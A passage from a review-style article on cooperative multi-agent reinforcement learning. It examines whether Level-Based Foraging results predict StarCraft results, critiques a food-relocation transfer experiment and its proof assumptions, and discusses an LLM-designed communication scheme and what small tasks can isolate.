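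*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) raised similar concerns after reviewing 75 cooperative MARL papers from 2016 to 2022. It found trends that cast doubt on the field's rate of progress and proposed a standard protocol. Some recent work is more careful. The 2026 memory audit used ten seeds and a significance test, and *JaxAHT* tuned each method separately within a fixed computing budget. But the foraging papers above still define their own tasks.

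### Do foraging results predict results on StarCraft?

Xu et al. and Zhu et al. tested the same methods on both Level-Based Foraging and StarCraft, which gives some evidence of how well a ranking on one holds on the other. CW-QMIX is a variant of QMIX, while DT2GS, GoMARL and RODE divide agents by group, role or subtask.

| Method | Foraging | StarCraft | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-QMIX | Competitive | Unsatisfactory | Xu and colleagues |
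| DT2GS | Slightly behind CD3T | Consistently below the best | Zhu and colleagues |
| GoMARL | Slightly behind CD3T | Close to CD3T on some maps, behind on two of the hardest | Zhu and colleagues |
| RODE | Failed | Failed to learn efficient policies | Zhu and colleagues |
| CDS | Failed | Failed to learn efficient policies | Zhu and colleagues |

The two methods that failed on foraging also did badly on StarCraft, but good results on foraging did not always carry over to StarCraft. Failure on foraging does not reliably predict failure on StarCraft either. EMC and MASER failed on foraging in the 2025 benchmark, although both had done well on StarCraft. Rare early rewards are less of a problem in StarCraft because agents also earn rewards for damaging enemies.

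Researchers made these comparisons while testing their own new methods against a handful of others. The results are enough to show that a foraging score cannot replace a test on another game, but not to measure how closely the rankings agree.

### Moving the food

Jiang and colleagues tested transfer more directly, by moving the food after training:

1. They used QMIX to collect 9,000 episodes with the food in nine different positions. The teams ranged from untrained to fully trained.
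2. They trained a transformer to choose actions from the current episode and similar stored episodes.
3. They placed the food at random and let the team play several episodes with the food in the same place. The agents could use their new episodes as well as the stored ones, but their networks did not change.

On both grids, this method adapted faster than the methods it was compared with. Two of those methods could not learn from earlier test episodes, and they did much worse on foraging.

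The test covers only one kind of change. The same three agents always start in the same cells, so they can reuse a search route that worked in training. The researchers treated the 7×7 and 9×9 grids as separate scenarios, so the results do not show whether a team trained on the smaller grid would succeed on the larger one. Their StarCraft test was broader, with training on teams of 5, 7 and 10 and testing on teams of 3 to 12.

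The added reward for reaching the food may also make foraging easier during play. Each agent's network receives the team's reward as an input, so when one agent reaches the food, its teammates get a signal even if they cannot see that agent. They can look up the episode later and compare it with their own movements, though the signal does not include the food's location. In ordinary foraging, teammates get no such signal when a lone agent reaches food it cannot load.

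Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return the team loses while it adapts. The proof assumes that, for some finite number *C*, no task is more than *C* times as likely in testing as in training. If training includes only nine food positions and testing includes others, the new positions have a training probability of zero, so no such *C* exists. The evidence that the method works with new positions therefore comes only from the experiment.

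### People, robots and language models

None of the five papers uses Wolfpack or Cooperative Navigation, and none tests its agents with people or physical robots. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's foraging games, people took the learner's place, so those games did not test a trained learner with human partners either.

To control a robot, a foraging policy would have to handle problems that the simulator leaves out. In the simulator, an agent that moves into an empty cell normally arrives there, and every agent's step takes the same time, so two agents can load an item together by repeating the action until it works. Real robots may slip, move at different speeds or damage an item by lifting it too early. A high foraging score does not show how a policy would handle these problems.

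The experiments with language models test a different ability from playing the game. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, reads a description of the task and of each number in the agents' observations. It then writes a short program that turns those observations into messages. The researchers train a separate network to reconstruct the full state from one agent's observations and messages, and use the results to request two revisions:

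- The first adds information that agents still cannot reconstruct.
- The second adds information that some agents can reconstruct but others cannot.

The program then stays fixed while the agents learn to play with QMIX. The language model designs the messages but takes no part in the game. On StarCraft, the average win rate rose from 68.5% with the first program to 77.8% after one revision and 82.9% after two. On foraging, agents with the final messages did almost as well as QMIX agents that could see the full state. These results do not show how well a language model would forage, or whether it could cooperate with a partner that did not use its messages.

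### What a small task can isolate

That last comparison also shows why small tasks are useful. The researchers trained QMIX once with each agent's own observations and once with the full state. The two versions were otherwise the same, so the gap between their scores estimates how much the restricted view lowers the team's performance. Agents that exchanged messages closed most of that gap on foraging, so the messages probably supplied most of the missing information that mattered.

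The same comparison is harder to interpret in more complex games. The full-state version was supposed to be an upper limit, but agents with messages beat it in simulated football. They also had higher average win rates than it did in all three scenarios of a randomised StarCraft benchmark. In one scenario they won 67.9% of games, compared with 64.8% for the full-state version, although with five seeds this difference could be due to chance.

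The size of the full state alone doesn't convincingly explain the football result. The researchers suggest that the full state has too many numbers in football and slows learning, but their football state has at most 26 numbers. The state in their fixed StarCraft scenarios has up to 296, and there the full-state version did about as well as the agents with messages. The football result could reflect the messages, the extra network that processes them, or the way QMIX uses the state.

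Jiang and colleagues' foraging experiment has a similar advantage because only the food's position changes between tasks. A team that fails to improve either hasn't found the food or has found it but not used that information. In their hardest StarCraft test, the tasks differ in the number, types and starting positions of the units, and any of these differences could cause a failure.

A small task isolates a skill only if researchers change one thing at a time, and even then a team can fail for reasons other than lacking that skill. A team that never loads any food may be unable to coordinate, or it may have had too few early successes to learn from. Starting some training episodes with the agents already beside the food would help separate these explanations. If the team then learns to load food together but still fails when the agents start far away, it has trouble finding the food or gathering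 there.

Researchers could test a learner's ability to read an unfamiliar partner in the same way. Suppose two foods each require both agents, there is time to collect only one, and the partner chooses between them at random. A learner that ignores the partner would succeed about half the time. They could also train a second learner that is told the partner's choice at the start. If the second learner succeeds 95% of the time and the learner being tested only 50%, the latter has not learned to infer the choice from the partner's movements, or infers it too late to help.
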